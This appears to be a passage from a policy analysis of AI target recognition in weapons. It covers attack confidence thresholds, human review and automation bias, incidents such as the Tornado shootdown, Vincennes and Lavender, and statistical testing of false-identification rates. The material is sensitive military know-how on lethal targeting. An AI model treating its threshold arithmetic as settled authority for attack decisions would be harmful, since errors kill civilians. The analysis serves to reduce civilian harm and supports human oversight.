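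### A launcher about to fire and a parked lorry

Two hypothetical cases show where these positions differ. In the first, a vehicle seems to be raising a launch tube and could fire within two minutes, which leaves no time for another look. If it is a launcher, its rocket will kill 20 people in a town; if it is a crane lorry, an attack will kill two workers. In the second, a lorry that may be carrying ammunition is parked beside a house, and a drone can watch it for an hour at no risk.

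| Position | Launcher, p = 0.80 | Launcher, p = 0.40 | Parked lorry, p = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmitt and Schauss' formula, taken literally | Attack | Attack | Keep watching |
| Corn | Attack | Possibly attack | Standard met, but the duty to verify remains |
| Haque | Attack if the evidence is substantial | Hold fire | Keep watching, then attack only if convinced |
| Ferzan's floor | Attack | Hold fire | Floor met, but the duty to verify remains |
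| Proof beyond reasonable doubt | Hold fire | Hold fire | Keep watching |
| No number | Commander decides | Commander decides | Keep watching |

For the lorry, the disagreement hardly matters, because an hour of safe observation is feasible and the law requires the force to use it. Seeing nobody load or unload the lorry would also be evidence. If the probability was still 0.97 after the hour, a harm ratio of 99 to 1 would rule out an attack.

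Suppose a system is 0.40 confident that a vehicle is a launcher whose rocket would kill 20 people, and attacking it would kill 2 civilians if the system is wrong. Counting only lives, the threshold is 2 / (2 + 20), or about 0.09, so the formula favours attacking a vehicle that is probably civilian. If killing counts as ten times as bad as failing to prevent a death, the threshold rises to 0.50, but it falls back to 0.09 if the rocket threatens 200 people. A large enough number of threatened people will outweigh any fixed weight, which is the best argument for a floor, meaning a minimum confidence below which no attack is allowed. A single high threshold for every case could forbid an attack on the launcher even at 0.80 confidence, and 20 people could die as a result. A floor avoids both problems if the confidence required above it varies with the stakes. For positive identification (PID),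 the floor should be well above one half, because 51% would not ordinarily be called reasonable certainty.

### Two documented cases

Public accounts of how forces choose these settings are rare. One concerns a Royal Air Force Tornado that an American Patriot missile destroyed during the 2003 Iraq war, as the aircraft returned to base in Kuwait (The Register, 2004, quoting a British accident summary). The Patriot system had identified the Tornado as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly was not working. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, the board of inquiry found that the Patriot's criteria were "very broad" because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and thought they should have been "much tauter" and based on the known Iraqi threat. The fault lay in the target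 profile more than in a confidence score, but a threshold chosen for use everywhere can likewise be too loose where many friendly aircraft are flying.

Fortune (2024), citing an investigation by the magazines +972 and Local Call, reports that Israel's Lavender system rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. People with high ratings became potential targets, but the cut-off is not public. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, describes the rating as a probability of affiliation, but a count of matching characteristics is not a probability unless someone has calibrated it. The training data included some civil defence workers, which could have raised the ratings of other civil defence workers.

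Common Dreams reports the investigation's finding that officers accepted 90% accuracy, so they knew in advance that about one in ten people marked was not a Hamas fighter. If 90% was the average, the least certain identifications on the list fell below it. Anyone who attacked those people on the rating alone was treating a wrongful killing as less than nine times as bad as sparing a fighter. The Israeli military gives a different account, and Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) tries to reconcile the two.

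The investigation, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, also reported that some houses were hit when the targets were not at home, because officers had not checked in real time. The probability that a person is a fighter therefore has to be multiplied by the probability that the person is at home. If these are 0.90 and 0.80, the chance that the strike hits a fighter is at most 0.72.

A limit on bystander deaths is separate from the confidence threshold. The investigation's sources said that the army allowed 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. The researcher Steven Feldstein said in a Washington Post article, reprinted by the NZ Herald, that Israel appeared to have lowered its threshold for acceptable civilian casualties. A loose limit increases the harm from misidentification. If 10 of 100 such strikes hit the wrong person and each strike kills 15 bystanders, those 10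 strikes kill 150 bystanders for no military gain.

### Who should set the threshold

Engineers can measure how many errors each threshold produces, but they have no special authority to decide how many are acceptable. *CATWAY* makes a similar division, in which the model estimates probabilities and the operator supplies the losses. Weapons reviewers, the lawyers and specialists who check whether a new weapon can comply with the law, can set a minimum confidence threshold and forbid uses in which the system cannot reach it. But they work long before an attack and do not know what a particular launcher threatens. The commander knows, or should know, and is the right person to set a stricter threshold.

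The threshold should differ by class and place. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the penalty for refusing varies from one object to the next, so the threshold varies too. A commander could require more certainty for a lorry-mounted launcher than for a warship, and more in a city than in a desert. The threshold rises in a city if a mistake there would kill more people. If launchers are rare there, p already falls, so staff should not also raise the threshold for that reason.

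Raising the threshold in the field should be easier than lowering it. An operator who sees children near a target should be able to raise the threshold or stop the attack immediately. Lowering the threshold is riskier, so only a named commander should be able to do it, for a stated area and period, and never below the floor. This may be too slow for a crew under attack, so the force can approve a self-defence setting in advance, limited to objects that are closing on the crew.

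### A possible procedure

1. The force restricts the task to a class of objects that are military by nature, in a stated area and period.
2. Weapons reviewers set a floor that applies to every attack, however valuable the target.
3. The commander's staff fill in a loss table, including bystanders, with a range for each loss. They adopt the strictest threshold that the ranges produce. A harm ratio of 50 to 1 gives 0.98 and 100 to 1 gives 0.99, so a disagreement of that size doubles the accepted rate of error.
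4. They estimate what a second look costs and how often it would settle the matter, and raise the bar accordingly. The weapon looks again whenever that is feasible, even if p is already above the bar.
5. Engineers convert scores into probabilities for that area, with a range, and the weapon compares the low end of the range with the threshold.
6. Staff estimate the number of wrong attacks over the whole operation. The commander either accepts that number in writing or limits the number of attacks.
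7. The force records every setting, who chose it and who may change it.

The fifth step is the weakest because a wrong base rate can badly distort the probability. A commander can choose the values in a disputed loss table and answer for them, but nobody can choose the probability. If staff think launchers are five times as common as they are, a vehicle scored at 0.998 really has about a 0.990 probability of being a launcher, and the chance of error is one in 100 instead of one in 500. Unfamiliar objects, such as the lorry carrying steel pipes that scored almost exactly 0.998, are a worse problem because engineers may have no data from which to estimate a range.

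## What human confirmation adds to a machine identification

If engineers can't establish how likely a flagged vehicle is to be a lawful target, a force can have a human reviewer confirm each identification before an attack. The reviewer's approval is further evidence about the vehicle. How much it adds depends on how often the reviewer approves lawful targets and how often they approve civilian vehicles.

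### How much an independent reviewer adds

In the earlier example, 19 of the 29 flagged vehicles were launchers and ten were civilian, so a flagged vehicle had a probability of about 0.66 of being a launcher. Suppose a reviewer then examines every flagged vehicle, accepting 90% of the launchers and 5% of the civilian vehicles, and makes mistakes unrelated to the recogniser's. The reviewer passes about 17 launchers and, on average, half a civilian vehicle, so the probability that an accepted vehicle is a launcher is:

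17.1 / (17.1 + 0.5) = 0.97

The same result follows from the odds. A flagged vehicle has odds of 1.9 to 1 of being a launcher. The reviewer accepts launchers 18 times as readily as civilian vehicles (0.90 / 0.05), so an approval multiplies the odds by 18, to about 34 to 1.

A reviewer who approves everything accepts both kinds of vehicle at the same rate, which leaves the probability at 0.66. It would also stay at 0.66 if the reviewer rejected half the flags at random, so a large number of rejections does not show that the review works.

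Most reviewers fall somewhere in between, checking some flags properly and passing others without looking.

| Reviewer | Launchers accepted | Civilian vehicles accepted | Share of accepted vehicles that are launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 19 | 10 | 66% |
| Checks half, passes the rest | 18.1 | 5.3 | 77% |
| Checks nine in ten, passes the rest | 17.3 | 1.5 | 92% |
| Checks every flag | 17.1 | 0.5 | 97% |

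Skipping one check in ten nearly triples the share of accepted vehicles that are civilian, from about 3% to 8%.

Even a reviewer who carefully checks every flag may not raise confidence enough to justify an attack. If a wrong attack is 99 times as bad as a missed target, the threshold is 99%. To raise confidence from 66% to that level, a reviewer who accepts 90% of launchers could accept no more than about 1.7% of flagged civilian vehicles. If the area held only two launchers, a flag would be right 16% of the time, and the reviewer who carefully checks every flag would raise that to only 77%.

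### When the reviewer shares the machine's errors

These figures hold only if the reviewer and the recogniser make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both look at the same image. Suppose seven of the ten flagged civilian vehicles are lorries carrying steel pipes, which look like launchers to a person as well. The reviewer accepts 90% of these lorries, the same rate as for real launchers, and 5% of the other three vehicles. About 6.5 civilian vehicles then pass along with the 17 launchers, and the probability that an accepted vehicle is a launcher is 0.73 instead of 0.97.

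A second reviewer with the same picture would barely help. If the second reviewer also accepts 90% of launchers and 90% of pipe lorries, about 15 launchers and 5.7 civilian vehicles remain, and the probability that a remaining vehicle is a launcher is still 0.73. Each would have three approvals, including the machine's, all based on the same ambiguous image.

A test of the reviewer could easily miss this problem. Testers who showed the reviewer ordinary civilian vehicles might measure the 5% error rate correctly, but the civilian vehicles a reviewer sees in use are mostly those the recogniser misidentified. In face recognition, how well people catch false matches depends on the algorithm that produced them and on its security configuration, according to *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026). A stricter threshold would probably remove the obvious false matches first, leaving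 people with the closest look-alikes. A force should therefore test reviewers on its own recogniser's false identifications, at the threshold it will use.

Reviewers can share an error even when they have plenty of time. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), by a former US Navy fighter pilot turned robotics professor, attributes the mistake partly to faulty maps and partly to a review process that missed it. More reviewers working from the same maps would probably have repeated the error, as several stages of review apparently did at Minab.

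### Experiments on people who receive machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. It can make people follow wrong advice, or miss something because the machine raised no alert. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had attended university. Each person had to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds they identified ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst,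 and could change their answer. Some of the recommendations were wrong.

In the five easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of trials, and members of the public did so in 9.0%. Those percentages are of all trials, including those in which the advice was correct. Among trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates, adjusted for differences between the groups, were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

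The result is encouraging, but it doesn't measure the share of false identifications that officers would let through. A cadet who had already made the same mistake as the AI had no answer to switch, so the experiment did not count that error as automation bias, even though a reviewer who makes the same mistake as the machine won't catch it. The cadets also gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a gunner usually sees the box first. The two surveys were run in 2022 and 2025, so some of the difference between the groups may come from growing familiarity with AI rather than from military training.

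The experiment's evidence of strong algorithm aversion is probably weaker than it appears. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. They describe the comparison as limited to advice that contradicted a person's first answer, but it probably also includes many cadets who already had the right answer and kept it. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds. If about 44% of those came with AI advice, as in the experiment as a whole, there would have been about 519 rounds with advice, close to the 516 in the comparison. The wrong-advice figures don't have this problem, because only a switch counts as following the advice.

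Other studies disagree about how common automation bias is. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker when specialists did tasks from their own jobs, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. Trained analysts may therefore do better than the classic experiments suggest, at least when they have a reason to care about the answer, but an analyst hurrying to approve the two-hundredth target of a shift may perform more like the online workers.

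A more accurate machine can make its reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose engineers improve the recogniser in the launcher example so that it flags five civilian vehicles instead of ten, but the reviewer trusts it more and accepts 20% of those flags instead of 5%. The number of wrong attacks then doubles, on average, from 0.5 to 1.

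### Whether the reviewer should see the score

Showing the reviewer a confidence score can help if it is well calibrated for the area, because the reviewer can spend more time on doubtful cases. A badly calibrated score can be worse than none. For example, a vehicle that scored 0.95 in a balanced test had a probability of only 0.28 of being a launcher on a road where launchers were rare. If an independent reviewer accepts the identification, the odds rise 18-fold and the probability reaches 0.87. A reviewer who treated the displayed 0.95 as the starting probability would calculate 0.997 and expect one mistake in about 340 such attacks, when the true rate would be one in eight.

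There is little direct evidence on how numerical scores affect people who approve attacks, but the West Point experiment tested how people respond to descriptions of an adviser's reliability. Participants were told that some advisers had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the conditions and that others were still being tested. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases after advice from the first kind and 4.6% after advice from the second. The public hardly distinguished between them. Cadets thus paid attention to a statement about reliability, which is good if the statement is true. In the experiment, however, correct and incorrect advice was assigned at random, so the advisers described as better tested were no more likely to be right.

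*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes a hypothetical, more informative display for an officer guarding a camp. It shows the system's confidence in several explanations for some moving figures, along with the features that contributed most to each. The system gives playing and running similar scores and digging a lower one, and the officer concludes that the figures are children at play. The officer can see what to check from the alternatives, but couldn't from a single label with a percentage. However, Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

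A sensible procedure is for reviewers to record their own identification before seeing the machine's label and score. This takes longer than approving a box on a screen, but it lets the force check later whether the reviewers were adding anything.

### USS Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

Two military disasters show how a human decision can go wrong in opposite ways when people work with automated air defences.

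On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off seven minutes before the missile launch, according to an account published by the U.S. Naval Institute that draws on the official investigation. A crew member queried the airliner's transponder but misused the control and received a reply from an Iranian military plane on the runway, in a code that F-14 fighters were known to use. The crew attributed that reply to the airliner. They also believed the airliner was at a very different altitude from the one their instruments showed. The investigators called this "scenario fulfillment", meaning that people fitted the evidence to the attack they expected.

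Kahn and colleagues go further and write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification. In the Naval Institute's account, the instruments gave the right altitude and people misread the situation, which could be true even if the system never recognised an airliner. In both accounts, people introduced an error that the equipment had not made. The transponder reply also shows that a second source is useful only if it concerns the same object as the first.

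In March 2003, a Patriot crew accepted the system's mistaken identification of a British Tornado as a missile and shot the aircraft down, killing both airmen. The British accident summary noted that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that this crew had about a minute to decide. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. On 2 April, another Patriot battery destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot operated largely automatically and called for its operators to be more involved.

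In both the Tornado and Vincennes cases, the people deciding whether to fire needed reliable evidence that could contradict their first belief, and enough time to consider it. The Tornado crew would have been no safer under a rule that people should defer to the system, and a rule of distrust would not have corrected the mistaken altitude on the Vincennes.

### Lavender and the twenty-second review

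The best-known claim about hurried approval concerns the ratings reportedly produced by Israel's Lavender system. In April 2024, +972 and Local Call cited six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers in reporting that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The same sources gave the 90% accuracy figure and said that staff had checked several hundred of the system's selections by hand before the army approved its wider use.

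If those claims are right, the review added almost nothing. Suppose the system marks 100 people, of whom 90 are fighters, and two of the other ten are women. Checking each person's sex removes the two women and raises the share of fighters from 90% to 92%. It does not remove a male civil defence worker or a man who shares a fighter's name.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. Responsible Statecraft repeats the claim that approvals took a few seconds, but Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect, citing later reporting by the Washington Post. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders would accept. That would shift responsibility from a careless reviewer to the people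 who set the threshold. The military has not published review times or refusal rates that would settle the dispute.

### The pace of targeting in the Iran war

The American campaign against Iran in 2026 raised the same question on a much larger scale. According to a Washington Post report cited in The Conversation's *US military leans into AI for attack on Iran*, American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Klare gives the White House's total as more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, which is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. In May Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that the Maven Smart System and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also says the time needed to synchronise targeting fell "from weeks to hours". He does not say how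 long a person spends checking each target.

A fast campaign could still have careful reviews if enough people do them. If each of 1,000 targets needed 30 minutes of one person's time, 42 people working 12-hour shifts could finish in a day. But a main attraction of the software is that it needs fewer people. Kahn and colleagues recount that before 2026 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Twenty people on 12-hour shifts would have about 14 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, even if they did nothing else. Many targets in Iran were probably fixed sites that staff had examined before the war, so the public figures on the rate of strikes don't show how long the reviews took or whether people had time to make a real check.

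Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans make the final decisions on strikes, according to the moderator of the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*. But Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, warned that human approval "could end up just being a mere formality". According to the Brennan Center, the Pentagon is also reportedly using AI to evaluate whether targeting is legal. If the same system recommends a target and helps assess whether striking it is legal, both results may be based on the same mistaken file.

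The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in Congress held a hearing on military AI on 16 September. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their warning that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. Months earlier, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) had called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states agree on rules. The moratorium would stop hurried approval of machine recommendations, but also the use of software that might catch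 human mistakes.

### The case that machines correct people

Supporters of military AI can reasonably object that this discussion compares machines with an ideal reviewer, when real reviewers are tired, busy and sometimes afraid. Stanley recalls that when Project Maven began, analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies. A machine does not tire over a shift that long. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls for urgent attention to autonomous targeting but accepts that there is a serious case for it, since AI can process information faster and on a larger scale than any human team.

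People have also misidentified many targets. In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. According to Technology and Society's article, someone aboard an American radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter, but a colleague on the same aircraft, who was talking to the fighters, did not know. One government investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the accident. The article also cites research showing that people under time pressure tend not to weigh all the relevant information. Even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and react, which matters when a gun is defending a ship.

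These cases show that people make fatal errors, but not that a recogniser would have made fewer. The 2024 Pentagon figures suggest the opposite, since they show that Maven was less accurate than human analysts, though the system may have improved since. The article concluded in 2019 that computer vision was too unreliable to select moving targets. Its author would require proof that autonomous weapons perform significantly better than people in similar circumstances, and argues that armed forces will be obliged to use them if they ever meet that standard.

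The evidence better supports letting software warn against an attack but not recommend one. A program that compared the altitude the crew reported with the instrument readings might have helped on the Vincennes. In northern Iraq, a shared record of cleared flights might have stopped the F-15s. If people trust such a warning too much, they miss a target, whereas trusting a false target cue too much can kill a civilian. Missing a target is still dangerous when it is about to fire, so developers have to measure false warnings too.

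### What a useful check needs

The reviewer needs evidence that the recogniser did not use, such as a second sensor, a recent report from troops nearby or a current record of civilian sites. In the camp scenario, the officer can also talk to other soldiers in person or by radio, which the software cannot do. The separate source should address the remaining doubt. A thermal camera may show whether a pipe lorry has a launcher's hydraulics, but not whether an ordinary lorry is carrying shells or flour. Someone must also confirm that both sources concern the same vehicle.

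Reviewers need enough time to check each target properly, so a force can test how long a proper check takes and limit the number of targets per reviewer accordingly. At ten minutes each, a reviewer working a 12-hour shift without a break could check 72. The rule for targets left unchecked when time runs out matters just as much. Suppose the reviewer reaches only 60% of the flags in the launcher example. If unchecked vehicles count as approved, only 81% of the accepted vehicles will be launchers. If they count as refused, the share remains 97%, but the force attacks about ten launchers instead of 17. Unchecked targets should count as refused unless the force has approved a self-defence setting in advance.

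The reviewer should be able to stop an attack without permission, and only a named commander should be able to overrule the refusal, with written reasons. A junior analyst who must justify every refusal to a superior, but no approval, will soon learn that approving causes less trouble. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior commanders rather than with an individual's automation bias.

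For each target the software flags, the force should record the reviewer's first identification, the sources consulted, the time spent and the final decision to approve or refuse. A reviewer who decided at random would also refuse many targets, so the number of refusals alone doesn't show whether review works. The force needs to follow up refused vehicles where it can to learn how many were civilian. It can also test reviewers on known false identifications in exercises not connected to a weapon. The record must also show what the software contributed. The US military said it could not determine whether it had used AI in reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*.

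## How to test for false identifications before deployment

A force can find out how often a recogniser flags civilian vehicles only by running it on civilian vehicles and counting the flags. The recogniser in the earlier example flagged 1% of them as launchers. If the developer of a real system claims a much lower rate, testers have to work out how many civilian vehicles the system must leave unflagged before a commander can believe the claim.

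### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a developer claims that a system flags fewer than 1% of civilian vehicles. Testers show it n vehicles, chosen at random from the kind of traffic it will meet, and it flags none of them. The calculation is the one used earlier for launcher labels, except that testers now accept a 5% chance of being wrong about the limit instead of 0.1%. A system with a true rate of 1% must therefore have at most a 5% chance of a clean result:

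0.99^n ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that satisfies this is 299. For a claim of 0.1%, it is 2,995. Engineers often use a shortcut, the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 3 divided by the number of error-free trials.

The 95% confidence level describes the test method, not the particular system being tested. A system that flags 1% of civilian vehicles will pass the 299-vehicle test about one time in 20. If a force tests many bad systems and few good ones, a large share of those that pass will be bad.

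One error in 299 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, so the test no longer supports the claim. Testers can plan a larger test that allows for a few errors. Each row of this table supports the same claim, an error rate below 1% at 95% confidence.

| Errors allowed | Vehicles needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
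| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |

The smallest test costs the least, but it fails a quarter of the systems whose false identification rate is one-tenth of the claimed rate. A developer with a good system should therefore want a larger test.

Testers have to fix the number of vehicles and the pass mark before they start. If they keep adding vehicles after an error until the result looks acceptable, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. The same problem arises when a developer submits one version after another. If ten versions all have a true error rate of 1% and each is given a new 299-vehicle test, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

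### From an error rate to positive identification

In the 1,000-vehicle example, a false identification rate below 1% still left a third of the flagged vehicles civilian. No official text defines positive identification (PID) as 99%, but this example uses that threshold because it applies if a wrong attack is 99 times as bad as a missed target. If the system flags 19 launchers, 99% of its flags are correct only if it also flags, on average, no more than about 0.19 civilian vehicles (19/99) out of 980, or about one in 5,100. To show that rate, testers would need to run the system on about 15,300 civilian vehicles without a single flag.

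| Launchers among 1,000 vehicles | Highest rate of false flags if 99% of flags are to be correct | Error-free civilian vehicles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | about 1 in 420 | about 1,250 |
| 20 | about 1 in 5,100 | about 15,300 |
| 2 | about 1 in 52,000 | about 156,000 |

The recogniser in the example would produce about 153 false flags in the middle test.

The calculation also assumes that the system finds 95% of launchers. If testers had only 20 launchers and the system found 19, the true rate could be as low as 78%. With fewer correct flags, fewer false ones would be acceptable, and the limit would tighten from one in 5,100 to about one in 6,200. This uncertainty affects the limit much less than the base rate does, so it makes sense to spend most of the testing effort on civilian vehicles.

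Testers could instead measure the share of correct flags directly, by collecting 299 flags in realistic traffic and checking that every one is a launcher. The test would need about 15,700 vehicles, including some 315 different enemy launchers, and few forces could assemble that many launchers.

All these rates are per vehicle, and a weapon may scan the same vehicle many times. The one-in-5,100 rate therefore has to be the chance that the system flags a civilian vehicle in any of those scans.

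### Repeated images of the same vehicle

A camera running at 30 frames per second takes 300 pictures of a lorry in ten seconds. The lorry, the light and the background hardly change in that time, so if the recogniser gets the first picture right, it will probably get the other 299 right too. The 300 pictures are therefore much closer to one independent trial than to 300.

Statisticians have a formula for the equivalent number of independent trials. With N images, m images of each vehicle and a correlation ρ between results for the same vehicle, it is:

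N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose a developer reports no errors on 15,300 images, made up of 300 frames each of 51 lorries. If ρ, the correlation between frames of the same lorry, is 0.9, the images are worth about 57 independent trials. The upper limit on the error rate is then about 5%, rather than the one in 5,100 it would be if every image were independent. When there are no errors, ρ can't be estimated from the test data, so it is safer to count each vehicle as one trial.

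The system can also misidentify many different vehicles for the same reason. A test of 15,300 lorries filmed in one dry week at one desert base provides good evidence about that base in dry weather, but it includes no snow or mud and perhaps only a few models of lorry. Testers should spread the sample over many places, days and makes of vehicle, and report how many of each they used.

### Civilian look-alikes

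Even a large random sample may contain very few of the vehicles most likely to fool the system. If one civilian vehicle in 1,000 is a lorry carrying steel pipes, a sample of 15,300 will include about 15. If the system correctly identifies all 15 as civilian, its true error rate on pipe lorries could still be as high as 18%. The overall test result would be excellent, but a force that then used the weapon near a pipeline yard could kill several drivers.

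A test needs two sets of civilian vehicles. One is a random sample of traffic, which gives the overall false identification rate. The other is a deliberate collection of look-alikes, such as crane lorries, fuel tankers, farm machines and lorries under tarpaulins, with a separate result for each type. Testers should not merge the two sets, because the second contains a much higher share of look-alikes than real traffic does. Nor should they put the look-alikes in a "don't care" class, which is left out of the scoring.

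The collection should also include known vehicles in strange positions. In a 2019 article in Technology and Society, Mary Cummings gives the example of a recogniser that misidentified a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine when they were turned to unusual angles. She points out that a bus on its side is rare in everyday driving but typical of a battlefield. Recognisers have improved a great deal since 2019, so a current one may not make the same errors, but the example is still a reason to test for them.

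### What simulation can and cannot replace

The pictures of the bus and the fire engine came from a 3D simulator. A simulator can show a vehicle from every angle, add rain or smoke, and change one thing at a time until the recogniser fails. It can also run thousands of complete flights, including ones too dangerous to stage, such as a refusal two seconds before impact. Engineers can then look for real vehicles in the conditions where the recogniser failed on simulated ones.

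Simulated images can reveal failures, but they can't establish how often a recogniser will fail on real images. A simulated lorry lacks details that its programmers didn't think to include, and the recogniser may respond to those details. Rainey and colleagues trained networks on simulated radar images, and the networks at first misclassified most of the real ones. Even if a recogniser made no errors on a million simulated lorries, that would not show that its error rate on real lorries is below one in 5,100.

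Testers can check a simulator by comparing its results with real images of the same vehicles in the same conditions. This works well for common errors. If the system fails on 20% of real images and 21% of simulated ones, the simulator is probably a fair guide. For an error that happens once in 5,100 vehicles, the comparison would need tens of thousands of real vehicles, which would be enough to estimate the error rate with little need for the simulator.

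Recordings are a better substitute for staged trials. A force can run the software, with no weapon attached, on surveillance video of ordinary roads. If a road is known to have no launchers, every launcher flag is false, so nobody has to label the vehicles the system does not flag.

### A test plan

The test plan starts with a written description of where and how the force will use the system, covering the sensor, height, viewing angles, weather, season, region and expected traffic. Three viewing angles, day and night, three kinds of weather and two seasons make 36 combinations. To show an error rate below 1% in every combination, the system must identify a total of 10,764 vehicles without an error. If the true rate were exactly 1% everywhere, about two of the 36 combinations would still pass by chance. The force can shorten the test by leaving out some conditions, but it must forbid the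 weapon's use in them and ensure that operators can recognize them.

Next, the testers list the classes and state the highest acceptable rate of false identification for each civilian type and for friendly and protected vehicles such as ambulances. They set the attack threshold before they see any test results. They then measure errors above that threshold, because calibration averaged over all scores can hide a dangerous gap between confidence and accuracy at the highest scores.

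Testers record refusals separately from correct answers and check that the system meets its minimum coverage, the share of vehicles for which it must give an answer. Trials should continue after each refusal to establish what the weapon does next.

To test the system on unfamiliar objects, a separate team chooses vehicles, decoys and camouflage without telling the developers what they are. The team should include people who know the farming, building work and transport in the area of use. The results apply only to the objects the team thought to include, which is one reason to keep checking after the system enters service.

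Developers should retest the system after any change to the model, threshold, sensor or image processing. In Lee and Kim's radar experiments, a single additional training pass made one network much less accurate on test images. A retest should include every vehicle that an earlier version misidentified, plus a new random sample. If developers see the same test images after each update, they will gradually fit the system to them. An independent office can prevent this by keeping the images secret and reporting only the results.

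### American rules on testing

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in the AGORA collection of AI policy documents, summarises it as setting requirements for testing and for people to be able to intervene if a weapon behaves in unintended ways. The January 2023 text calls for realistic tests against an enemy who takes countermeasures, and for new tests after changes to the system. Developers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. The requirement gives no number, so failure rates of one in 100 and one in 5,100 could both satisfy it.

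Certain autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this senior review, but not the legal review, if the military need is urgent. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces legislative text that amends the federal code to require notice of such waivers. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has said little publicly about how it applies the directive to specific weapons.

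On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and required a review every year after that. An update could change the requirements in the 2023 text. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that fielded systems should be "robust, steerable, controllable", and a law-firm summary on Mondaq says that agencies must test AI systems for security and reliability. But the memorandum is also meant to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

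Senator Ruben Gallego objected to that combination. In a letter to Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid update that weakened the reviews would risk friendly fire and harm to civilians. He asked what would offset the danger if the revision shortened testing, and whether the office developing autonomous weapons had staff assigned to address civilian harm.

The Pentagon's December 2024 manual, DoDM 5000.101, gives more detailed guidance on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It covers how each programme plans its tests, but the programme's own requirements determine how many errors the system may make. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational testing to shrink to 46 people, about half its earlier size. A smaller staff can still write a demanding test plan but will have less time to check a developer's claim that 15,300 images count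 as 15,300 separate trials.

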